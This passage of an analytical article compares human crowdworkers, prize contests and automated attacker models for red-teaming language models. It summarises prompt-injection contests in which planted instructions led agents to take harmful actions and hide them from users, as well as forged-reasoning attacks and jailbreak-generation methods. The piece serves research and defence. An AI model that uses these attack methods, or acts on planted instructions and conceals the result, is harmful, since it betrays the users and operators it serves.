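The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the 0-to-4 scale, with more at 0 than at 4. Ganguli and colleagues also calculated a harmlessness score for every reply and used the lowest score in each conversation as a second measure of how badly the assistant had behaved.

By both measures, the prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because in their earlier tests the same prompt had made models less toxic, especially the largest. Those tests used a fixed list of text openings for the model to continue. They suggest that such openings may be less adversarial than a live conversation with a person trying to cause trouble. The result is some of the study's best evidence for using crowdworkers, since the fixed tests had made a weak defence look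 strong.

Rejection sampling was the hardest defence to beat at every model size, although at 52 billion parameters the RLHF model matched it on harmlessness score. The researchers had the impression that rejection sampling often stayed harmless by being evasive, which leaves red teamers with little to report but also makes the assistant of little help to ordinary users.

The paper's main finding is that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger, while the other three model types show no such trend. The harmlessness scores support this, but the workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any model type.

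Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to get high harmlessness scores, so their good results on that measure are partly a result of that training, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. Each RLHF model also learned from a scoring model of its own size, so the largest assistant learned from the largest scoring model. The improvement may still be real, because the scoring model learned from people's choices and its scores generally agreed with the workers' ratings, though attacks with the same rating had widely varying scores. The workers' ratings also have problems, since people often disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

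Some conversations were very harmful even with the best defences. Rejection sampling and RLHF improved average scores, but both still produced many low-scoring replies.

### A small number of people

About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 of the workers. These workers averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The dataset therefore reflects the habits and imagination of a few dozen people much more than its size suggests. Payment per set of conversations encouraged workers to save time, and some did so by filling in templates.

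Workers also varied widely in skill, which Ganguli and colleagues estimated from how low a harmlessness score each person's attacks tended to produce. These differences could have distorted the comparison between models if the best attackers happened to face certain models more often. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, adjusting for each worker's ability, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the recruitment platform, and the main results held.

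The workers were also an imperfect sample of the people who will use an assistant. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25, and about two thirds had a college degree, roughly twice the national share. Anthropic ran the survey anonymously, so nobody can check whether workers from different backgrounds attacked differently. The claim that people bring their own ideas of harm is therefore plausible but untested in the largest early dataset.

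### What the work does to people

A crowdworker has to imagine harmful requests and read the answers. Before starting, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had managed such work at large technology companies. They then gave workers specific warnings about the content and encouraged them to choose only topics they could tolerate. They also recommended breaks, time limits and switching to other kinds of task.

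Anthropic gave more support to a second group, which read and labelled 1,000 of the finished conversations. These reviewers could not choose the topics, so Anthropic thought their job might be riskier. It hired only Upwork workers, paid them for their time and let them preview each conversation and skip it if they wished. They also shared a chat channel with each other and the research staff.

The paper reports that the attackers enjoyed the task and felt no significant negative emotions. However, its published survey figures cover only the reviewers, 15 of whom submitted 49 responses. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed. Positive feelings were stronger but modest, at 0.92 for inspired and 1.73 for attentive. The survey was optional and the replies were sporadic, so people who disliked the work may be missing. Most of the attackers worked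 through Mechanical Turk and did not have the reviewers' support network.

Pendse and colleagues note the positive responses at Anthropic but also cite interviews and press reports in which red teamers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They argue that red teaming can hurt people in ways that content moderation does not, because red teamers play a malicious role and help create the harmful material, while moderators look at it. They support this with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real, and some stress remained when they could communicate with her only by text.

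Much of this argument rests on comparisons with other workers, including soldiers and slaughterhouse workers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red teamers themselves, so nobody knows how common serious harm is. It is probably less likely for someone who has five short conversations on subjects they choose than for someone assigned to work on sexual abuse for months.

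*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that crowdworkers often do this work alone, without the training or mental health support that a technology company may give its employees. But a staff job does not guarantee good treatment. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers consistently said that their institutions failed to acknowledge the psychological toll. One said that managers had reassigned men who were uncomfortable with sexual content until only women were working on it.

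This burden is a fair argument against using crowdworkers, but automation removes only part of it. Someone still has to read harmful replies to check the judge's decisions, which is similar to the reviewing work for which Anthropic took the most precautions.

### The comparison Anthropic planned

Ganguli and colleagues described fully manual red teaming as expensive and possibly slow. They planned to compare it with automated methods on how well the attacks work, how varied they are and what kinds of harm they uncover. They were well placed to do so because Ethan Perez, the first author of DeepMind's study, also co-authored theirs. They do not appear to have published the comparison.

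Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released their crowdworkers' attacks, partly so that others could use them to build automated methods, as OpenAI's researchers later did. They were following the example of the BAD dataset, which they describe as widely used, and they thought such data was too expensive for many researchers to collect themselves. They also recognised that someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model.

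### Prize-seekers and experts

Since 2025, the largest human red-teaming efforts have been public competitions, most of them run by Gray Swan, a security company that also made one of the attacker models in Anthropic's tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The targets were agents, assistants that can use tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. Participants could attack in the chat or plant instructions in material the agent would read. Chat attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for planted instructions.

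*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models, using only planted instructions. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide that action from the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

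| Study | Attackers | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | about 35%, self-rated | per task or per hour |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | over 62,000 (3%) | prizes |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 (3%) | prizes |

Participants in the competitions faced newer models and had to meet specific goals, while Anthropic's workers chose their own goals and rated their own results. The lower success rates in the competitions therefore do not mean that the participants were less skilled.

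Crowdworkers and prize-seekers differ mainly in their incentives. Anthropic's crowdworkers earned the same whether or not an attack worked, so they had little financial reason to persist with a difficult target. A prize-seeker earns nothing for failure and may try hundreds of times.

Prizes also influence the attacks people write. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the top scorer won $8,000, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned a further $200. A rival could take that $200 by finding a shorter prompt, so the attacks collected are probably shorter than those people would otherwise write.

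Like Anthropic's crowd, the competitions depended heavily on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single person, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers also replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A few attacks by someone who can beat a strong model may therefore be more useful to a developer than many that beat only weak ones.

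GPT-Red beat human red teamers on scenarios from this competition, but Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not make it universally better than people. The competition also left out much of what supporters value in human attackers. Participants wrote one piece of text for an agent to read. They could revise it and try again, but they never held a conversation with the agent.

Experts are useful when an attack requires specialist knowledge. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for help with weapons or drugs, and the researchers were unsure whether those workers could tell if the answers were dangerous. The researchers suggested bringing in organisations that specialise in such subjects. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

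The distinction between competitors and professional testers is becoming less clear, as strong performers in Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests can be invited to do paid testing work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan began a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

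Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. When the contests began in 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the most successful attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes much more technical skill, though Fredrikson thinks a student without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly. Anyone who can type can still attack a dialogue assistant that only chats, so crowdworkers are still a reasonable stand-in for many of the people who will attack one.

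## The case for using both

Many researchers think people and models should share the work of red teaming. People would supply the ideas, rules and judgements, and models would use them to write far more attacks than people could. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind called their automated method a complement to manual testing, partly because it seemed to find different failures. Their classifier rated 36% of the crowdworkers' questions in BAD as offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of the attacker model's zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those it wrote after reinforcement learning.

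Teams can also use the two methods in sequence. Chouldechova and colleagues think manual red teaming is still critical for discovering new kinds of attack. They cite Anthropic's view that it can be a "precursor" to automated tests, which then measure how often the known failures occur.

### What DeepMind's attacker owed to crowdworkers

Perez and colleagues say that their method does not rely on test cases written by people, which is true of the zero-shot questions. But the later methods all relied on the scores of a classifier trained on BAD, so those attackers were learning to elicit replies that BAD's crowdworkers would have called offensive.

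Two other experiments used the crowdworkers' words. In the first, the attacker saw sample conversations before holding its own. These came from a pool of 85 conversations in BAD, each with at least seven offensive replies from a chatbot. In the second, which looked for bias, the researchers took 20 offensive questions from BAD and replaced the group named in each with a placeholder. The attacker saw five of these templates at a time and wrote 100,000 new ones, or 5,000 for every human question. It also produced 10,000 group names from a list of 31 that the researchers had compiled.

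The chatbot was offensive more often about majority groups, such as white men, than about many minorities. The researchers suspected that the wording of the chatbot's own prompt was the cause. Some of the generated groups were useless, including gnomes and people who like brunch, so the researchers recommend that a person review any bias this method finds.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic write that the DeepMind method "bootstraps from the BAD dataset". The method costs little partly because Facebook had already paid for that data. Anyone who wants to test for offensive language can save money by reusing it. In 2022, a developer testing for a harm that nobody had labelled would have had to pay for new labels, unless a short program could detect the harm. Developers can now often use a general-purpose language model as the judge, which requires fewer labels.

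### Extending human prompts

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to show a model some attacks and have it write more. Anthropic did this on a large scale for Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how to train a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, without asking people to label harmful replies. The red-team prompts came mostly from a model:

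| Training stage | Prompts written by people | Prompts generated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Added for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Total | 42,496 | 631,477 |

People wrote about 6% of the prompts. These came from Anthropic's earlier red teaming, and each is part of a conversation, which may be why they outnumber the 38,961 attacks in the public release.

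Models also did most of the work that followed. In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, often harmfully. It then criticised its answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and rewrote it. After four rounds per prompt, the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picked the less harmful reply from each pair, a job crowdworkers had done in Anthropic's earlier study. People still made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and crowdworkers tested the finished assistants.

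People supplied the original attacks and the principles, while models supplied the safer answers, the judgements of harm and most of the attacks. The experiment did not measure how much the generated prompts helped, because Bai and colleagues used the same mixture of prompts in every reinforcement-learning run to compare other parts of the method fairly.

### Expanding a written specification

People can also leave the writing of attacks to a model and specify what the attacks should cover. In *AART* (2023), Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues at Google describe a procedure for developers who are testing a new product:

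1. The developers decide what the test should vary, such as the kind of harm, the region and the type of text requested. A model lists examples of each.
2. The developers remove irrelevant examples and decide how many prompts they want for each of the others.
3. A model combines items from the lists into prompts. One prompt might combine fraud, Mexico and a press release.
4. The developers check the balance of the finished set. This needs no further labelling, because each prompt carries a record of the items that went into it.

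The researchers tried this on an imaginary writing assistant with users around the world and produced 3,269 prompts about dangerous or illegal activities. They judged 92.5% of a sample of 120 prompts to be useful for testing. The set covered the chosen harms and regions better than existing collections, which people had made for other purposes.

Radharapu and colleagues skipped the editing in the second step for this demonstration, although they call human review critical in real use. The results support that view. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia made up 53.4% of all the regions mentioned, and cockfighting was among the five most common harms. A developer could have corrected both in a few minutes. The researchers expect the model to find common problems, leaving human experts free to look for rare ones.

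Even the wording of a specification affects how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) started with five organisations' instructions for human red teamers, including those for BAD and for Anthropic's 2022 study. A model adapted each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. One attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them automatically and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

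The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. The finding about level of detail is more reliable because the researchers varied it directly, whereas the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which differed in many other ways. The attackers were all models, so crowdworkers might respond differently to the same changes. Still, the instructions a developer writes for an automated attacker partly determine what it finds.

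### Recombining tactics from real users

Some of the best human material comes from chatbot users who were not hired to red-team. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, used records of real chatbot conversations. The researchers started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged and kept about 16,850 prompts that could draw a harmful reply from a model with light safety training.

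The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in a joke. GPT-4 then searched the full set for these tactics and any new ones, and found 105,438 examples. A program sorted them into 5,688 groups with similar definitions. To build an attack, another model rewrote a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. Two filters removed attacks that had drifted off the subject or become harmless.

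Anthropic's crowdworkers used fewer tactics per prompt than real users did. GPT-4 identified an average of 1.77 in 500 prompts from the company's 2022 data, compared with 6.26 in the users' prompts. This comparison favours the users, because the researchers had kept only user prompts that worked on a model with some protection. The crowdworkers may also have had little need for elaborate tactics, since almost half of their attacks were on a weakly protected model.

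The researchers compared their method, WildTeaming, with PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each reply from the target. Both methods attempted the same 159 harmful requests. They were about equally good at finding one successful attack per request, but WildTeaming was better at finding several different ones. For the table's second measure, each method gets 30 tries per request. The measure is the average of the shares of requests for which the method found at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successes.

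| Target model | Method | Requests with a success | Average for one to five distinct successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | WildTeaming | 79.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 78.6% | 44.9% |

The filters explain little of the difference. In a separate test on Vicuna, WildTeaming without the filters scored 83.4% on the second measure, against 56.1% for PAIR. The human tactics are a likely explanation, but PAIR also keeps revising earlier attempts, which may make its attacks more similar to one another. A fairer test would give WildTeaming's attacker tactics invented by a model.

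### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imaginary person, which an attacker model uses to decide what to ask and how to ask it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites a starting set of prompts to fit different kinds of harm and styles of attack. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tested four personas that they had written themselves. They also had a model invent personas to suit each starting prompt. The averages for six target models were:

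| Persona | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The expert personas raised the success rate, while most of the everyday ones mainly made the wording more varied. Deng and colleagues suggest that an expert's stated motives help an attack succeed, and that details of ordinary life bring in new settings and vocabulary. This explanation is tentative because there were only two written personas of each type. In an earlier version, Deng, Kim and colleagues' *PersonaTeaming* (2025), GPT-4o was the only target, and every persona outperformed RainbowPlus. The mother and yoga instructor personas lost their advantage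 when the researchers added other targets.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can be stereotypical and capture little of people's expertise and experience, so they built a tool that lets human red teamers write their own personas, edit the resulting attacks and ask a model for suggestions.

Eleven professionals wrote personas that a model used to generate attacks. Ten wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies and background details, while their fictional characters tended to have special skills. Some were less willing to pursue harmful subjects when the persona was written as "I", so a fictional character may make the work easier to bear. All eleven found some of the attacks surprising. They took ideas even from unrealistic ones, and rewriting prompts by hand remained their most common activity.

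The researchers concluded that the tool made red teaming more effective. However, each participant first spent about ten minutes working by hand, then ten with a simpler automated tool and finally 30 with personas. They had more practice and more time in the last session, so the study did not isolate how much the personas themselves helped.

### When human material narrows the search

An attacker model that starts from human prompts may stay close to them. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that methods that rewrite existing prompts generally have this weakness. When they plotted prompts by meaning, the rewritten ones overlapped heavily with the originals. They instead give the attacker a persona and no starting prompt. A second model predicts how many of six small target models each new prompt would defeat, and the attacker revises the weak ones.

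Of AutoRed's prompts with the highest predicted scores, 81.8% drew harmful replies from GPT-4o. The highest rate among four collections that Diao and colleagues class as human red teaming was 3.1%. This comparison is weak evidence about human attackers, because those collections are fixed lists of questions, while AutoRed's prompts had been selected and revised to succeed. ReNeLLM, which rewrites existing prompts, reached 74.9%, so starting from existing prompts can work well. The stronger objection to that approach is that it limits variety.

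*WildTeaming at Scale* gives an extreme example in AutoDAN, an older method that changes human-written jailbreaks step by step. AutoDAN found a successful attack on Vicuna for 89.3% of requests, but almost never found a second one that was clearly different. WildTeaming also uses human material, but it draws on thousands of tactics and combines them in a new way for each attack. The amount of human material and how a model uses it seem to matter more than whether the attacker starts from human work.

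A combined method can also inherit the blind spots of both sources. The people who write the first prompts may overlook a whole region or kind of harm, and the model that extends their work may also lack information about it or refuse to write about it.

### A comparison of mixed and single sources

The closest thing to a controlled comparison concerns image generators, so it is only indirect evidence about dialogue assistants. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, started with 1,000 prompts from an international crowdsourcing challenge in which participants tried to get unsafe pictures using requests that looked innocent. The researchers used the participants' explanations to identify seven strategies, such as using coded language or changing the place named in a prompt.

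Four language models then wrote new prompts from the human examples alone, from the strategies alone, or from both. Three automatic classifiers checked the resulting images: NudeNet for nudity, the Stable Diffusion filter mostly for sexual content, and Q16 for a wider range of harms, including violence and hate.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe by NudeNet | Unsafe by Stable Diffusion filter | Unsafe by Q16 | Places named |
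|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Models with human examples | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Models with human strategies | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
| Models with both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

Averaged over the three classifiers, the combined method scored 26% and the people 25%, so extending the human prompts did not weaken them much overall. But the combined method's average depends on its score on the Stable Diffusion filter, and it came last on the other two classifiers. Quaye and colleagues describe it as the most consistent method, though these figures do not seem to support that.

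The gain in variety is also hard to interpret. The combined set contained 27,650 prompts, about 28 times as many as the human set, and a larger set will usually name more places. One of the seven strategies also had the models change the location. Comparing the human set with a random sample of 1,000 combined prompts would have been fairer.

Quaye and colleagues warn that a narrow set of human examples could lead models to repeat its biases, and that models trained mainly on English may fall back on stereotypes about other cultures. Refusals also caused gaps, because language models given only the strategies refused so often that the researchers settled for 1,050 prompts. The researchers call the two single-source methods "purely automated", but one used human examples and the other used strategies that people had described. The experiment therefore compares different kinds of human help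 and doesn't include an attacker model that worked without any.

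## Which finds more failures when both attack the same model

In a fair test, people and attacker models would attack the same assistant with equal budgets, both would see its replies, and the judge would be one that neither side had trained against. None of the main comparisons published since 2022 meets all of these conditions. The one with the most human participants is by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, who analysed attacks on Crucible, a public platform where people practise breaking AI systems. The published figures disagree about which side does better:

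| Study | Target | Human side | Machine side | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | chatbot based on Gopher | 2,598 saved questions | 2,598 questions from each method | 11.7% of replies offensive | 3.7% to 42.3% |
| Nasr and colleagues | several models, most with added defences | hundreds of people, counted together | one search run of up to 800 queries | 100% of scenarios | 69% |
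| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | attacks from a public contest | GPT-Red | 13% of scenarios | 84% |
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 security challenges | users typing by hand | users with partly or fully automated attacks | 47.6% of challenges tried | 69.5% |

The unit and the definition of the human side vary from row to row, and much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

### Crowdworkers' questions against DeepMind's attackers

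Perez and colleagues at DeepMind compared their attackers with the crowdworkers who had written BAD. The dataset contains 2,598 questions that open a conversation, so they took the same number from each of their own methods. They put every question to the Gopher chatbot and used the same classifier to judge all the replies. To measure variety, they compared each question with 1,000 others from the same set and recorded how closely its wording matched the most similar one.

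The zero-shot and few-shot questions were more varied than the crowdworkers' but drew fewer offensive replies. The two most aggressive attackers trained by reinforcement learning drew more offensive replies but were more repetitive. The attacker with the strongest drift penalty roughly matched the crowdworkers on both variety and offensive replies, drawing an offensive reply 13.9% of the time against their 11.7%.

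The crowdworkers had several disadvantages. They had written their questions for other chatbots, and the standard one had about a hundredth as many parameters as Gopher. Their questions were fixed, while the trained attackers had learned from the Gopher chatbot's replies. The comparison used only opening questions, which excluded the later turns, where BAD's workers had been most successful. More than half of BAD's 5,784 conversations contributed no questions, presumably because they did not open with one.

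The classifier that scored the replies was trained on BAD, so it was probably more accurate on replies to the crowdworkers' questions than on replies to the machine's. Its scores also served as the reward for the trained attackers, so some of their successes may be harmless replies that they learned to elicit because the classifier flags them. Mazeika and colleagues later criticised several red-teaming papers for scoring attacks with the measure the attacks had been optimised for. The difference between 13.9% and 11.7% is about 57 replies, which the classifier's errors could easily produce.

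The zero-shot attacker was the only one that had learned nothing from the target, so it is the closest match for the saved human questions. The crowdworkers' questions succeeded about three times as often as the attacker's, but this comparison favours the crowdworkers, who were trying to cause offence, while the attacker's prompt asked for ordinary questions. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker trained on a particular chatbot can match opening questions from people who have never spoken to that chatbot, but poor evidence of how those people would have done in a live conversation with Gopher.

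Perez and colleagues also argue that their attackers found failures that people had missed. They listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them appear nowhere in BAD. But BAD records what other chatbots said, so some of these phrases may be particular to Gopher, and crowdworkers would have had no chance to find them. The count also doesn't show how many of the failures in BAD their attackers missed.

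### The problem with replaying old attacks

*HarmBench* tested DeepMind's zero-shot and few-shot methods alongside jailbreaks written by people. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, using a common list of 510 harmful behaviours. For most of these behaviours, they used a classifier based on Llama 2 to determine whether the target had tried to do what the attacker wanted. A common procedure was needed because, under the refusal-phrase matching used in earlier papers, changing the length of the target's reply alone could move an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

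No attack worked well against every model, although every model was vulnerable to at least one. On the Llama 2 chat models, which were among the hardest to break, the most effective attack was GCG, an automated method that uses the target's internal calculations to adjust a prompt piece by piece. It succeeded about 32% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% on the 13-billion-parameter model. GCG beat both the human jailbreaks and the 2022 methods on these models, but it needs access to the target's internals, which crowdworkers don't have.

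The human attacks in *HarmBench* were existing jailbreaks. Nobody revised them when a model refused, whereas GCG tuned its prompts to the target. The result helps rank attacks that a developer can run automatically, but it is little evidence of what people can do with a new model.

Results from Nasr and colleagues give an idea of how much a fixed attack can understate an attacker. They used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which an assistant reads emails, chat messages and other material that an outsider could have altered. AgentDojo comes with a ready-made attack text. The researchers compared it with an automated search that kept revising its attack for each target:

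| Target without added defences | Ready-made attack | Automated search | Median queries before the search's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The ready-made text scored zero on GPT-5 Mini, but people in the live competition run for the same paper broke the model even when it had extra defences. The ready-made text therefore understates human ability.

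The contest described by Dziemian and colleagues provides similar evidence. The organisers collected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on every model. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B but only 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Yet participants who attacked Opus directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Only 44 of the replayed attacks had originally beaten Opus, and at least half of those worked again. Attacks tailored to Opus made up less than 2% of the collection but about a third or more of the successes on that model.

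Replaying attacks can also overstate people's success, although using attacks written for other targets can have the opposite effect. The collection contains only attacks that had worked on at least one model, so it leaves out the roughly 97% of contest attempts that failed. Replay results also depend on chance, since an attack that worked once often failed when the organisers repeated it on the same model.

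Attacker models have a similar problem when they learn to attack one family of models and are then used on another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes results from Shade, Gray Swan's attacker model, on 85 recorded agent tasks. It advises caution when comparing target models, partly because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. A low success rate on another company's model could mean that the model is robust or that Shade had learned to exploit weaknesses the model doesn't have.

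### Live competitors against an automated search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a comparison in which people attacked the models live. Their competition and their automated search shared 29 scenarios, all prompt injections from AgentDojo. Each scenario combined a task for the assistant, a harmful action for the attacker to cause, a model and a defence.

In each round of the search, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes eight versions of an attack. The program tries them on the target, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program then gives Gemini a selection of earlier attempts and their scores to improve on. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario.

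At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%). Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated methods to find every vulnerability.

The 100% figure treats all the competitors as one attacker, which greatly favours people. Usually fewer than 500 people tried a given scenario, but that can still mean hundreds of independent attempts. If 200 people work independently and each has a 2% chance of solving a scenario, at least one will succeed about 98% of the time. Individual rates in the competition could be very low. On GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.3% of submissions got past three of the defences.

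The search had only one run per scenario, so it could not start again if it got stuck on a poor idea. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs and that most progress came in the first 100 to 200 queries, so several short runs might have worked better than one long one. If every fresh run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, two runs would be enough in 90% of scenarios and three in 97%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the nine scenarios where the search failed were probably harder than the rest.

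People also appear to need fewer queries. The best participant needed as few as 50, but this number seems to leave out the queries of everyone else trying the same scenario, which a developer who hires a crowd also has to pay for.

Comparing the search with individuals removes the humans' advantage in numbers. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. These three were probably more committed than most competitors, and certainly more than a typical crowdworker, so the search would probably have beaten an average participant easily.

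But the human competitors also had a harder task. To score, they had to make the assistant complete the user's task as well as the harmful action, whereas the search only had to cause the harmful action. Shorter attacks also earned competitors more points. They did not know which defence they faced, if any. Against defences that filter out suspicious text, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. People also spent much more time on some scenarios than on others. Nasr and colleagues say a more reliable test would give everyone the same number of attempts at each scenario.

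Success rates from an open competition depend heavily on who takes part and when. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence, but 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. The filter blocks suspicious text, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More likely, the two challenges attracted different people, or competitors reused in one what they had learned in the other.

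### GPT-Red against contest attacks

The search in that comparison used a general-purpose model with no special training in red teaming. OpenAI's GPT-Red was trained for red teaming, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that its advantage over human attackers was much larger. Wallace and colleagues rebuilt scenarios from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by models, and targeted GPT-5.1, which was already several versions old.

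A prompted GPT-5.5 that could not query the target did about as well as the human attacks. When it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, its success rate rose substantially. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did best. In its announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

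The size of this gap depends on whether people had written their attacks for GPT-5.1. The announcement describes both sides as attacking that model. In the original contest, however, participants attacked 13 models under false names, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds. The published accounts do not specify which attacks make up the 13%, but the contest records make some explanations more likely than others:

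- **The share of live attempts that succeeded.** This is unlikely, because even the weakest model in the contest gave way to only 8.5% of attempts.
- **The share of scenarios in which anyone beat GPT-5.1.** The organisers' collection includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. People must therefore have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%.
- **Replays of attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1.** At least half of these should have worked again, as they did when the organisers repeated them.
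- **Replays of the whole collection.** A rate of 13% would be plausible here, since replays succeeded 2.5% of the time on the most robust model and 53% on the least.

The 13% is therefore probably an average over attacks that people mostly wrote for other models. If OpenAI used the full collection, only 4% of the attacks came from people attacking GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reconstruction may also have differed from the contest in ways that changed the rates. For example, the contest organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, including GPT-5.1.

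On this reading, the most closely matched comparison is between the human attacks and GPT-5.5 without access to the target, since neither could adapt to GPT-5.1. Their results were roughly level. GPT-Red's much higher score reflects both its training and its ability to test drafts. The comparison with GPT-5.5 using the same testing tool shows that training helped, but OpenAI has not published a comparison in which people had the same access and number of queries.

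GPT-Red may well beat a crowd under equal conditions too. Its success rate was 84%, while the contest records show a rate of at least 32% for people. The human rate would be higher if GPT-5.1 was used in only some of the 41 scenarios, which is possible, so the true gap could be anywhere from fairly small to very large.

Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red has not covered. The organisers had already chosen the scenarios and goals, so the experiment could not test this, and a person who noticed an unexpected way to misuse the assistant would have earned nothing for it.

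New classes of attack are also hard to credit to either language models or people alone. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the target's private reasoning, but Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers found them at around the same time. Contest participants had also used forged reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues count 13,878 such attempts, with a success rate of 4.3%, the highest of the 27 strategies they identified.

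### Manual and automated attempts on one platform

Mulla and colleagues compared far more people, and both groups attacked live. Their data came from Crucible, a platform run by the researchers' employer, the security company Dreadnode. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. The platform confirmed each success automatically, so the results did not depend on anyone's opinion of harm.

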